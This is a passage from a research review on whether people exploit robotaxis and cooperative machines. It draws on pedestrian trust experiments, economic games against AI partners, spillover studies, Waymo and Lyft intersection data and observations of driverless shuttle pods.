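Researchers have mostly measured how people feel after repeated encounters, rather than what they do. Chang and colleagues had 33 people cross an unsignalled junction as often as they could in 20 minutes, among commercial robotaxis and a Pony.ai car that kept driving past. Trust in automated cars was higher afterwards. It rose more among people who felt comfortable dealing with such cars, and time alone had no significant effect in the final statistical model. Participants rated that comfort after the crossings, so a good experience may have raised both scores. A drone recorded how they walked, but the published results concern trust, and people who trust a car more don't necessarily step out earlier.

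*Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles* (Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth, 2022) came closer to measuring boldness. Participants stood at the roadside in three sessions over five days and held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. The "automated" car had a light band on its roof and was driven by a person hidden inside the seat. It stopped in half the trials and drove past at 20 km/h in the rest. The table gives the average share of the car's approach, from 40 metres away to 2 metres, during which the 17 people in the analysis felt safe to cross.

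| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car that stopped | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Human-driven car that stopped | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| Automated car that drove past | 49% | 47% | 49% |

People grew a little calmer in front of the automated car when it was stopping, although the change wasn't statistically significant, and they grew no bolder when it wasn't stopping. Their feeling of safety rose most with the human-driven car, so they were probably getting used partly to the experiment itself. The automated car didn't always yield, so they also had no chance to learn to expect it to yield every time.

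Other experiments also suggest that people become calmer with experience. Joisten and colleagues describe a video study by Faas and colleagues in which people made faster and more confident decisions over three sessions. Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024) tested 24 people in virtual reality and 28 online, and found that repeated encounters with cars that signalled their intentions raised trust and reduced mental effort. The nearest thing to growing boldness was in the Dutch field test, where participants who slowed down behind the "automated" car before overtaking it cut back in more closely over successive runs. Those who overtook without slowing showed no such trend.

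In most of these studies, participants never get to push and see the car give way, which is the experience that matters most for exploitation. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, note that experimenters mainly use pre-programmed cars that don't react to the person in front of them. Pushing has no effect on these cars, so participants can't learn from it.

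### When an update makes the lesson wrong

Suppose a pedestrian has seen 100 yields when an update makes the fleet refuse to yield one time in ten. Pushing stops being worthwhile at a refusal rate of 2 per cent. On average, the first refusal comes at the tenth push. If the pedestrian gives old and new encounters equal weight, they then estimate the refusal rate at 2/112, or 1.8 per cent, and keep pushing. A second refusal at the twentieth push raises the estimate to 2.5 per cent, and they go back to waiting. People with more experience of the old policy keep trusting it for longer.

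Someone who hears about the update can discard the old count and watch the cars for a while before trying anything. But people may get no warning, as with Waymo's shift to a brisker style. An update that makes the fleet more yielding is less dangerous but can go unnoticed for longer, because people who have given up pushing won't find out until they see someone else try.

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, created a similar situation in a walk-in simulator. Sixty people read beforehand that an approaching car would stop for them whenever a light band on it pulsed, and this held true in one practice trial and 18 later ones. In the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at 30 mph and would reach them in under three seconds. Thirty-five per cent of the participants walked onto the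 road.

By the rule of succession, 19 confirmations leave a refusal risk of about 5 per cent, which is too high for the pedestrian in the example. But the researchers had also told the participants what the light meant, and a simulated car can't hurt anyone. The other 65 per cent stayed off the road, presumably because they could see that the car wasn't slowing down. Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), in *Pedestrians’ Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle’s Intent to Stop*, likewise found that people looked at a car's display before deciding but didn't necessarily follow it. An outdated belief is most dangerous for people who have stopped checking the car's speed.

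People can react to a failure at once, but the reaction may not last. In an experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, ratings of risk rose sharply after the light had misled participants, and trust fell. They cite an earlier study in which a false signal also cut trust sharply, but trust recovered as soon as the signal worked again. Regaining trust that quickly is sensible after a one-off fault. But if a fleet failed to yield one time in ten after an update, it would lead people to step into the road again, because the fleet would still yield the other nine times.

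None of these experiments followed a real fleet through an update, and a laboratory failure is much easier to notice than a modest change in how often cars give way. If the pedestrian for whom cars have already yielded 100 times pushes ahead twice a day, they would need about ten days to discover the change, and two cars would not yield in that time.

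## Experiments on how people treat cooperative machines

Economic games can test whether people are as reluctant to take advantage of a machine as of another person. This is hard to judge on a street, where the risk of a crash and the presence of bystanders also affect what people do. The games remove both influences, because participants play for small sums against a partner they never see. The experimenter can then change only whether that partner is a person or a program.

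### Taking advantage of a partner who has cooperated

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments with 1,975 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person played one game, once, and knew whether the partner was a human or an AI agent. The agent cooperated at random, at the same rate as people had with one another in the same game and role. Human and AI partners were therefore about equally cooperative and differed only in how they were labelled.

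In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. Each point was worth two cents. The second player is in much the same position as a driver in front of a car that has already stopped. The partner has cooperated and can no longer respond, so taking advantage earns the second player an extra 60 cents at no risk.

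Seventy-five per cent of second players gave up the 60 cents when their partner was human, but only 34 per cent did when it was an AI agent. Since h is zero here, those who gave up the money presumably did so because their dislike of taking advantage of their partner outweighed the gain.

The table gives the main results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 70 points each if both cooperate and 30 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 100 points and the other gets none.

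| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% | not asked | not asked |

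None of the differences in expectation was statistically significant. People expected the machine to cooperate and were more willing to take advantage of that, so distrust does not explain why they cooperated less with it. First players in the Trust game could benefit from a partner's kindness only by cooperating themselves, and they treated human and machine partners alike.

### Chicken for points

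Chicken is the game closest to a contested encounter. In the version Karpus and colleagues used, two players who both wait get 70 points each and two who both push get nothing. A player who pushes against one who waits gets 100 and leaves the other with 20. If h is the probability that the partner pushes, then

push = 100(1 − h) and wait = 70(1 − h) + 20h,

so pushing is the better choice whenever h is below 60 per cent. The actual figure was about 31 per cent for both kinds of partner. Pushing would have earned 69 points on average and waiting 54.5, so someone who waited gave up about 29 cents. Most people waited all the same, 69 per cent of them with a human and 56 per cent with an AI agent.

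This gap of 13 percentage points is much smaller than the one in the Trust game, and less certain. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. In two-sided tests, the results for Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance, while the Trust result would easily meet it.

In 2020 the researchers ran Trust and Chicken again with new descriptions of the AI agent. Half the participants read that its earnings would go to the institution it represented. People again took advantage of the agent in Trust, but in Chicken they cooperated more than they had the year before. Karpus and colleagues attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general during the COVID-19 pandemic. The evidence is therefore weakest for Chicken, the game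 that most resembles traffic.

### Rivalry and guilt

People might take advantage of machines simply because they enjoy beating them. In most of these games, a player who exploits a cooperative partner both earns more and finishes ahead, so the choice alone doesn't show which of the two the player wanted. The Stag Hunt separates the two motives. Two players who cooperate get 100 points each. A player who defects gets 50 whatever the partner does, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing. A player who defects against a cooperative partner therefore finishes 50 points ahead of the partner but earns 50 points, or one dollar, less than by cooperating.

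Someone who mainly wanted to beat the machine would give up that dollar. Few did, and the difference between the 80 per cent who cooperated with AI and the 86 per cent who cooperated with humans was not significant. Among players who expected cooperation, the figures were 91 and 98 per cent. Karpus and colleagues attribute this small gap to people being less sure of their prediction about the AI agent. The result rules out a wish to win that overrides people's own earnings, but not a weaker one, worth less than a dollar to the player. That weaker wish could still change the decision in Chicken, where winning also earns the player more.

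The ninth experiment used a new game, Reciprocity, to find out how people respond to kindness. The first player can stop or continue, and so can the second. If the second player continues, they risk earning less than they would by stopping and cannot earn more, so continuing is a pure favour. The first player then either keeps four stars, worth 50 cents each, or splits them equally. Forty-three per cent shared with a human who had done them this favour, and 22 per cent with an AI agent. Those who kept everything reported significantly less guilt when the partner was an AI agent.

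Karpus and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people cooperate partly to repay a sacrifice. A person who cooperates has chosen to give something up, but a machine only does what its makers built it to do, so it has made no sacrifice to repay. If that is right, drivers will feel they owe little to a fleet they know is designed to yield.

### Japan and the United States

People's reluctance to exploit machines differs between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the earlier American players. The people in Japan played the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with translated instructions and similar payments.

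| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated as second player in Trust | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Japanese players who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5. Guilt may explain why the Japanese players held back, but the study found only a correlation.

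Karpus and colleagues found significantly less exploitation of machines in Japan than in the United States, with most of the difference coming from the Trust game. Across both games, 69 per cent of the relevant Japanese players cooperated with humans and 61 per cent with AI agents. The researchers calculate that their study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size, so it does not establish that exploitation is absent in Japan. The American data are from 2019 and the Japanese data from 2021, so the pandemic could have affected the comparison, though Americans still exploited machines in the Trust game in 2020.

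Karpus and colleagues argue that if people behave on the road as they do in such games, driverless taxis should catch on in Tokyo before New York. A company that set how cautious its cars are based on drivers in one country might then need a different setting in another.

### When people know that the partner is a bot

People have no chance to learn when they play only a single game. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same partner throughout. Half played with another person and half with a bot. Within each half, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and gave the others a false description, so that they could separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what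 people believed the partner was.

The bot used a learning algorithm, S++, that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. It got people to cooperate somewhat more often than human partners did (46 per cent of rounds against 41). But people who believed they were playing with a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, which cancelled the bot's advantage. This difference wasn't significant in the first round but appeared in the second, whatever the partner had just done. Another 190 people were told that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

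S++ retaliates, and participants who cooperated more with it tended to earn more. Selfishness alone therefore can't explain why people cooperated less with a known bot here, though it might in the Trust game. Some participants seem to have been prejudiced against bots, and 50 rounds of experience did not remove the prejudice.

The bot, S++, also adapted. Its target payoff starts at the level of mutual cooperation and falls when people defect. The target fell further with people who knew they were playing a bot, which made S++ less likely to aim for mutual cooperation. A company that trained its cars on their own encounters with people could create a similar feedback loop, unless its engineers corrected for it.

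### Games against language models

Experiments with language models have given mixed results. In a large online experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), people became less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. This result matches the earlier findings, which researchers sometimes call the machine penalty.

How the machine behaves can remove the penalty. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played with language-model agents that had a selfish, a cooperative or a fair persona. The fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as other people did, even though they sometimes broke promises made before the game. The selfish agents and the reliably cooperative agents drew less.

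*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested whether conversation increases cooperation. In the experiment, 234 students played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, most of them against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so games lasted five rounds on average. Participants cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds when they couldn't talk to the model and in 84 per cent when they could chat with it once before the game. Chatting before every round increased cooperation almost no further. With chat in every round, participants cooperated about eight percentage points more with the model than with another person, but this difference was no longer significant by the last three games.

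This is less surprising given how the model played. It nearly always opened by cooperating and seldom defected first, but when someone defected it retaliated, and for longer than people did. Its play looked most like tit for tat, in which a player copies the partner's last move. Each player earned 30 points a round for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 37 and the partner got nothing. Over five rounds with a tit-for-tat player, someone who always cooperates would earn 150 points, and someone who always defects would earn 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four). Constant defection would earn 185 against a partner that never retaliates.

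A fleet that yields to everyone resembles the partner that never retaliates. To play tit for tat with a driver, a car or the fleet as a whole would have to recognise that driver at the next junction and remember what happened at the last one.

The experiment also leaves open whether there is a penalty for the model when the two parties can't talk, which is the case most like traffic. Anwar and Georgalos had no group of people playing one another without chat to compare against. The sessions in which people chatted with the model took place in Lancaster and the others in Birmingham, so differences between the two groups of students could account for part of the effect of chat, or of the difference between partners.

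People also behave differently when the machine is one member of a group. In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and a bot repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a common pot. The 236 participants cooperated as much when researchers labelled the bot as AI as when they labelled it as human. One possible reason is that anyone who contributes less also harms the other two people. Blocking a robotaxi on a busy street likewise delays the human drivers behind it.

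Experience can also lead people to favour machines. Jiang (2025) reports three experiments in which 975 people chose their partners, and the bots were more generous than the humans. When the bots' identity was hidden, people credited humans with the bots' good behaviour and did not favour the bots. When it was disclosed, people at first chose bots less often, but they gradually learned how each kind of partner behaved and came to prefer the bots. Unlike drivers at a junction, people in a partner-choice game need the generous machine to keep playing with them, so they use what they have learned to seek it out.

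### Whether the habit carries over to people

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments, with 4,171 American adults, that tested whether playing with a bot changes how people later treat other people. Participants first played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner they believed was either a bot or a person. All these partners were programs, which always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit for tat. Participants then played ten rounds with a new human partner.

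In the first phase, people who thought their partner was a bot cooperated less than people who thought it was a person. When the partner always cooperated, the difference grew over the rounds, even though both groups were playing with the same program. The program's steady cooperation did not overcome the first group's reluctance to cooperate with a bot, and they took more advantage of it than the second group did. These repeated rounds are closer than any single game to a driver's experience with a fleet that always yields.

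The effect lasted into the second phase. In the first experiment, people who thought they had just played with a bot had about half the odds (0.48 times) of cooperating with their new human partner. Someone who would otherwise cooperate 60 per cent of the time would do so about 42 per cent of the time. The figure may overstate the effect on one person, because both members of each new pair came from the same condition and could make each other less cooperative. A second experiment mixed conditions within pairs, and Harrell and Traeger report spillovers in both experiments.

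People also cooperated more with the next person if their first partner had played tit-for-tat than if it had chosen at random. A first partner that always cooperated had a similar but smaller effect. Robotaxis that always yield might therefore make a driver more cooperative by setting an example of courtesy, but also less cooperative by getting the driver used to a partner who doesn't matter.

The change may also occur when people and machines work together. In *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality*, Pisch, Undorf and colleagues (2025) had 158 people solve a language task with a human or a chatbot, then measured how they treated others. They found that working with a chatbot can make people less prosocial. However, the participants weren't driving, and they all met the next person within minutes.

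### Taking turns with remote-controlled cars

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, ran an experiment closer to real driving. In it, 150 pairs of people steered small robot cars over the internet, each watching through a camera on the car. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single lane. A player could avoid a head-on collision by swerving off the road, but the car then lost 75 per cent of its speed. Each player's bonus began at $1.50 and shrank until the car reached the far end, and a crash meant no bonus for that round. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

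Some pairs drove manually. Others had cars that braked automatically once before an obstacle, swerved automatically at the last moment, or did both. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which players gave way as part of a pattern of taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
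|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The payoffs explain most of this. Let b be the value of an unobstructed run, c the loss from swerving yourself, and c* the loss from letting the car swerve instead.

| Your payoff | The other goes straight | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **You go straight** | 0 by hand, b − c* with automatic steering | b |
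| **You swerve** | b − c | b − c |

Suppose b = 10, c = 4 and c* = 3. Under manual control this is a game of chicken. If the other driver goes straight, you get 6 by swerving and 0 by crashing, so each driver has a reason to give way sometimes. Two drivers who take turns average 8 per round. Automatic steering replaces the crash with a payoff of 7. Going straight is now better than swerving whatever the other driver does, by 7 to 6 if they go straight and 10 to 6 if they swerve. Both drivers therefore keep going until the cars swerve, and neither gives way, so the other has no concession to return.

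In the notation used earlier, automatic steering makes C no larger than V, so pushing is the better choice at any value of h below 1. A fleet car that reliably gets out of the way changes the game similarly for the person facing it, who can treat a clash as a minor delay.

In the example, drivers with automatic steering would still earn more by taking turns, but in the experiment they would not have. They earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for manual drivers with messages, and more than even the pairs who took turns. The loss of reciprocity therefore cost them no money, but it may have left them less satisfied with their partners, because players were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them, regardless of their own earnings.

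However, payoffs can't explain why pairs with both kinds of assistance rarely took turns, even when they could send messages. Their cars braked and then crawled off the road, which made c* larger than c and restored the incentives of chicken, so taking turns would have given them the highest payoff. Shirado and colleagues think that people stop seeing the encounter as a shared problem once the machine will solve it, and these pairs did send fewer messages than manual drivers. Each condition had only 15 pairs, though, so a few unusual ones could shift the percentages considerably.

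The researchers then switched automatic steering on or off after the fifth round for 30 additional pairs, all of whom could send messages. Drivers soon stopped giving way once it was switched on. Those who had it switched off didn't start giving way significantly more often in the remaining five rounds, even though a head-on crash was possible again, so the habit persisted for at least a few minutes. Only 15 pairs had it switched off, and they kept the same partner throughout, so the result can't show whether they would have treated a stranger the same way.

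In this experiment, each participant was a human driver with some assistance who faced another human with the same assistance, not a fleet. The result is relevant to robotaxis only because of the payoffs and because people who get used to machines preventing crashes may lose the practice of giving way.

### From a few cents to a street

The small sums in these games are less of a problem than they seem. Someone who values their time at 20 dollars an hour loses under six cents by waiting ten seconds at a junction, so the 60 cents at stake in the Trust game is generous for a turn. The games fail to reproduce the possible loss on the road. The worst outcome in Karpus and colleagues' version of Chicken is a bonus of zero, so pushing is worthwhile up to an h of 60 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the driver and 2 per cent for the pedestrian in the earlier examples. A player who pushes for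 points may well stay on the kerb in real traffic, so the games show how people behave once they feel safe but give little evidence of how many will feel safe.

Single games are also more realistic for a fleet than for a neighbour, because a robotaxi doesn't treat people differently based on how they treated it before. But they leave out what people learn about the fleet over repeated encounters. Harrell and Traeger's study partly fills this gap by having people play ten rounds against a bot that always cooperates.

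Who bears the loss may matter more than either. In most of the games, the AI agent's points went to nobody, whereas a robotaxi may have a passenger who is late for work. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its earnings went to another person, and they expect people to cooperate more when they feel closer to whoever benefits. Drivers might therefore treat a robotaxi better when they can see a passenger in the back seat. People on the street can also be seen by others, sometimes including police, while players in an online game are anonymous.

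Because of these differences, the size of the effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size on the street. The direction of the effect is better supported, at least in the United States and where the machine can neither talk nor retaliate. Even under those conditions, 56 per cent of players in Chicken waited for the machine although doing so lowered their own payoff. No one played for more than one sitting, so the experiments cannot show how long such restraint would last among people who meet a fleet every day.

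## What has been observed around robotaxis and driverless shuttles

In the laboratory games, people could exploit a machine only by taking its points. On the street, people do several things to driverless cars, and news reports tend to call all of them bullying. The table separates four kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | What the person gets out of it | How far it depends on the car giving way |
|---|---|---|
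| Going first out of turn | A few seconds | Entirely, since pushing pays only if the car is likely to wait |
| Testing a car for fun | Amusement, and some knowledge of the policy | Partly, since any odd response will do |
| Blocking a car to harass its passengers | People who can't drive away | Entirely, since the car must stay put while someone stands close |
| Vandalism | An outlet for anger or protest | Very little, though a stationary car is an easier target |

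Of these behaviors, only going first out of turn is plainly a best response in the sense used for the game of chicken. A person who blocks a car relies on the same cautious rule but wants something other than the right of way. Someone who pushes in to save time can be expected to stop once the car yields rarely enough, whereas someone who is angry at the company may not care about the lost time.

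### Drivers who go first out of turn

The clearest case is still Rojas, the Austin driver who goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs. The other people in the InsideEVs article only describe how the cars drive, and none says they cut the cars off, although the headline reads "It's Not Just Her". Her clip is good evidence that one driver has formed the rule, but not of how often she acts on it or how many others do. She may also treat hesitant human drivers the same way. She says that Waymos usually wait longer at a stop sign than people do, and going during a long pause is milder than racing a car to the junction.

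Observers can easily mistake a self-driving car's failure to understand other drivers for bullying by those drivers. In 2023 Barry Brown and colleagues published an analysis of 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of Waymo and Tesla cars, focusing on moments when someone had to give way. Choi's *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* describes one clip in which a self-driving car at an intersection had the right of way but let five other cars go first. According to Brown, the other drivers had slowed down to offer the car its turn, but it didn't recognize the offer.

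A second clip shows the same problem with a family of four at the kerb of a residential street. The car slowed, and the two adults waved it on. It stopped beside them anyway and stood there for 11 seconds. When they began to cross, it started moving, and they jumped back. People who go first in such encounters may have given up waiting. Enthusiasts filmed the videos and chose which ones to post, so the collection can show how such muddles unfold but not how common they are.

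### Who goes first at all-way stops

The cars' own recordings come closer to giving a rate. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) searched two public data sets for intersections with a stop sign on every approach. One data set came from Waymo's cars in six American cities and the other from 20 cars that the ride-hailing company Lyft ran in Palo Alto, California. They found about 2,600 conflicts, in which two vehicles crossed or merged within ten seconds of each other and at least one changed speed markedly.

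For each conflict they calculated how hard the second vehicle would have had to brake to avoid the first. If its speed is v and its distance from the point where the paths meet is d, the required deceleration at that moment is

v²/(2d),

and the measure is the highest value reached before the first vehicle is through. A high figure suggests that the first vehicle forced its way in. They also measured the time between the first vehicle leaving the conflict point and the second one reaching it. The shares in the first row below follow from the study's counts, for crossing and merging together. The other rows give averages for crossing paths only.

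| | Waymo data | Lyft data |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car went first, among its conflicts with human drivers | 60% of 474 | 43% of 496 |
| Braking required, human after human (m/s²) | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Braking required, automated car after human (m/s²) | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Braking required, human after automated car (m/s²) | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Time gap, human after human (s) | 4.08 | 4.68 |
| Time gap, automated car after human (s) | 5.33 | 7.35 |

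Lyft's cars usually let human drivers go first, and then took more than seven seconds to reach the same spot. Waymo's cars went first in most encounters. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that human drivers bullied Lyft's cars more than Waymo's, probably because Lyft's drove more cautiously. They also estimated, moment by moment, which vehicle would arrive first if both kept their speed. They saw from inspecting the distributions that human drivers who ended up ahead of a Lyft car had more often been on course to arrive second.

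The order of passing fits that conclusion better than the braking figures do. Lyft's cars had to brake about as hard for human drivers as human drivers did for one another (an average of 0.65 metres per second squared against 0.61), and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two tests. All these averages are far below the 2.5 metres per second squared of firm braking in the pedestrian example, so drivers seldom forced Lyft's cars to stop sharply. None of the measures records who reached the stop line first, so a human driver who went ahead may have had the right of way, or may have gone because the car was slow to take its turn.

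Other differences between the two data sets could explain part of the gap. Palo Alto is one suburban city, and driving customs vary from place to place. The ten-second limit excludes the encounters in which the automated car waited longest, so Lyft's cars probably went first even less often than 43 per cent of the time. The drivers were also at an early stage of learning. The 2026 survey by Rahmani and colleagues dates both data sets to 2021, when robotaxi services were still very small, so few of these drivers can have met robotaxis regularly.

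In the Dutch field test by Soni and colleagues, drivers accepted smaller gaps when a car merely looked automated, which isolates the effect of what people believe about a car. The comparison of Lyft with Waymo concerns how the cars drive, because both fleets carried conspicuous sensors and people could recognise either. Together, they suggest that drivers push in partly because a car looks automated and partly because that particular car is hanging back.

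Drivers also had to brake harder when they followed an automated car through the junction than when they followed a human driver, and they came closer to a collision by the researchers' measures. Rahmani and colleagues think these drivers braked late because they couldn't tell whether the car was going or yielding. Impatience would produce the same result, because a driver who expects the car to be slow and starts moving before it has cleared the junction also brakes late.

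### Following distance in open data sets

Several groups have used similar recordings to study how closely people follow automated cars. According to Rahmani and colleagues, studies by Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) and by Zhang, Masoud and Masoud (2023) found that drivers behind automated cars kept shorter headways and varied their speed less. Li and colleagues (2023) also found shorter distances and time gaps in Lyft's data. An earlier test at Texas A&M University with an automated Chevrolet Bolt had similar results, and the drivers said they felt more comfortable behind the automated car.

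Two of the studies also found that the time to collision was longer behind automated cars, so the closer following may not be moral hazard. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A driver 20 metres behind a car and closing at 1 metre per second has 20 seconds, while one 30 metres behind and closing at 3 metres per second has 10. Following closely behind a car that drives smoothly can therefore leave more time to react than following at a distance behind one that speeds up and slows down.

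Jiao and colleagues (2024) doubt that the shorter headways reflect any change in people's behaviour. As Rahmani and colleagues summarise their objections, automated cars drive in different patterns from human drivers, the drivers behind them may differ from other drivers, and data that the automated cars collect themselves may be biased. The first objection is probably the most serious. If an automated car spends more of its time at steady speeds, and people always follow more closely at steady speeds, the average headway behind it will be shorter even if nobody has noticed that it is automated.

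The earlier inference that drivers who trust automated cars outnumber the sceptics is therefore shaky. To test it, researchers would have to hold the lead car's driving constant and vary only its appearance, as Zhao and colleagues did with ten drivers. A study by Ma and Zhang also found that people differ. Aggressive and moderate drivers became more aggressive around automated cars, and the aggressive ones were the most likely to exploit them. The remaining drivers showed no such change.

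### Pedestrians in front of vehicles without a driver

*Ghost Driver*, by Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, describes a study at Stanford University in the winter of 2015, before any city had a driverless taxi service. A driver hidden in a costume that looked like an empty car seat drove a Volkswagen with a fake lidar and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers around the campus. The team filmed 67 encounters, 49 where a car park exit crosses the pavement and 18 at a traffic circle busy with cyclists. A coordinator with a radio timed the car to reach the crossing just as someone was about to step out. Of the 30 people who agreed to an interview, 26 believed the car was driving itself.

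Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided walking in front of the car. Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and then briefly started again as the pedestrian was about to cross. Everyone else took a normal path, though some slowed down or stopped for a moment to see what the car would do. One interviewee was annoyed that the car had crept forward, but said they would have resented a human driver more for doing the same thing.

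Pedestrians had the right of way at that exit, and any law-abiding driver would have stopped. The study therefore shows that an empty driver's seat didn't deter people from claiming a right they already had. It doesn't show that people are bold in front of driverless cars, though it is sometimes read that way. It also didn't include a comparison with an ordinary car, and a Stanford campus has an unusually high share of people who are curious about technology.

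Hulse (2023), in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, studied encounters with four driverless shuttle pods that ran along a shared path in Greenwich, London, in 2018. The pods travelled at about 9 mph, each with a steward on board who could take over. Over five weeks, discreetly dressed researchers recorded 330 encounters around midday. In 66 of them, a pedestrian wanted to cross the path at a place with no marked crossing as a pod approached. In the other 264, pedestrians or cyclists met a pod travelling along the same path.

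As the pod approached, 89 per cent of pedestrians started to cross without waiting, compared with 60 to 65 per cent in the studies of human-driven vehicles that Hulse uses for comparison. This looks like the boldness that Millard-Ball predicted, but many pedestrians became less bold as they crossed. Forty-one per cent of all pedestrians stepped out and then walked round behind the pod, many of them slowing down to do so. Of the 48 per cent who crossed in front, about a fifth sped up on the way.

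People travelling along the path gave way much more often. When a pod came towards them, 95 per cent moved aside. When one came up from behind, 73 per cent did, and Hulse suspects many of the rest hadn't heard the quiet electric motor. She concludes that the trial did not bear out Millard-Ball's prediction. In a survey taken before the trial, 267 people who lived or worked in the borough also rated pedestrians as no safer around driverless vehicles than around ordinary ones.

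The threshold from the game of chicken, V/C, makes the two halves of the study easier to reconcile, because it falls as the value of going first (V) falls. Someone walking along a wide path loses almost nothing by stepping aside, so V is tiny and even a small risk makes them yield. Someone who wants to cross loses several seconds by waiting, so V is larger. People in groups moved aside less often than people on their own, which also fits, since they have to break up a conversation to make room.

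Hulse's study suggests that people do not start exploiting a driverless vehicle the moment they meet one, but it is weaker evidence about what happens later. The fading took place within single crossings, not over the five weeks, and the researchers could not tell who had met a pod before. No motor vehicles had used the path before the trial, so there was also no local record of how the same people behaved around human drivers. Hulse expects that caution could give way to risk-taking if people experiment and like the results.

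### Geoffrey Fowler's crosswalk

All this assumes that the cars yield. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler found that they often didn't at a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. According to Ionescu's summary of Fowler's December 2024 Washington Post article, he would step into the crosswalk, look at the approaching Waymo and wait to see whether it stopped. In one week he recorded more than a dozen that drove past.

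Fowler's total number of encounters isn't in the summary, so the refusal rate is unknown, but it was almost certainly above 2 per cent, the pedestrian's threshold in the earlier example. A dozen refusals would be 2 per cent only if he had met 600 Waymos in a week, or about 86 a day. Waiting was therefore the better choice for him at that crosswalk.

Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. That may explain how Fowler and Rojas can both be right about the same company's cars. A person who steps out, looks and pauses resembles someone who intends to wait. The car may respond differently to someone who keeps walking, but Fowler's test gives no safe way to find out. If the car yields only to people its software predicts will cross, its chance of yielding depends on how determined they look. Such a policy rewards people for looking determined, and polite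 pedestrians at a crosswalk lose the right of way that the law gives them.

The episode also shows that a widely believed rule, "Waymos always stop", can be wrong at a particular place and time. Fowler, who lived by the crosswalk, found this out by watching, but someone who had learned the rule from a video would have found out only once they were in the road.

### Testing a car for fun

Two people in Hulse's study played with the pods. One young man noticed a pod behind him and deliberately stayed in front of it, so that it stopped attempting to overtake and followed him slowly. Eventually he swore at it, made a gesture and let it through. Another man walked up to a pod and put his face almost against the window, which made it stop, then kept staring and waving into it with apparent delight.

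Neither man got anywhere sooner, so impatience doesn't explain what they did. Two encounters in 330 is about 0.6 per cent, one of the few figures available for how often people toy with a driverless vehicle. With so few cases, the true rate for that path could easily have been three times as high or much lower. The figure also comes from a slow shuttle that was new to the area.

Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, call such conduct griefing, a word from online games for players who spoil the game for others. They collected several examples, from playful to aggressive, during road studies that used a hidden driver like Stanford's. They believed theirs was the first public video of people griefing an automated vehicle, and they wanted to start a discussion of how to design for it. The examples show the range of what people do, but not how often they do it.

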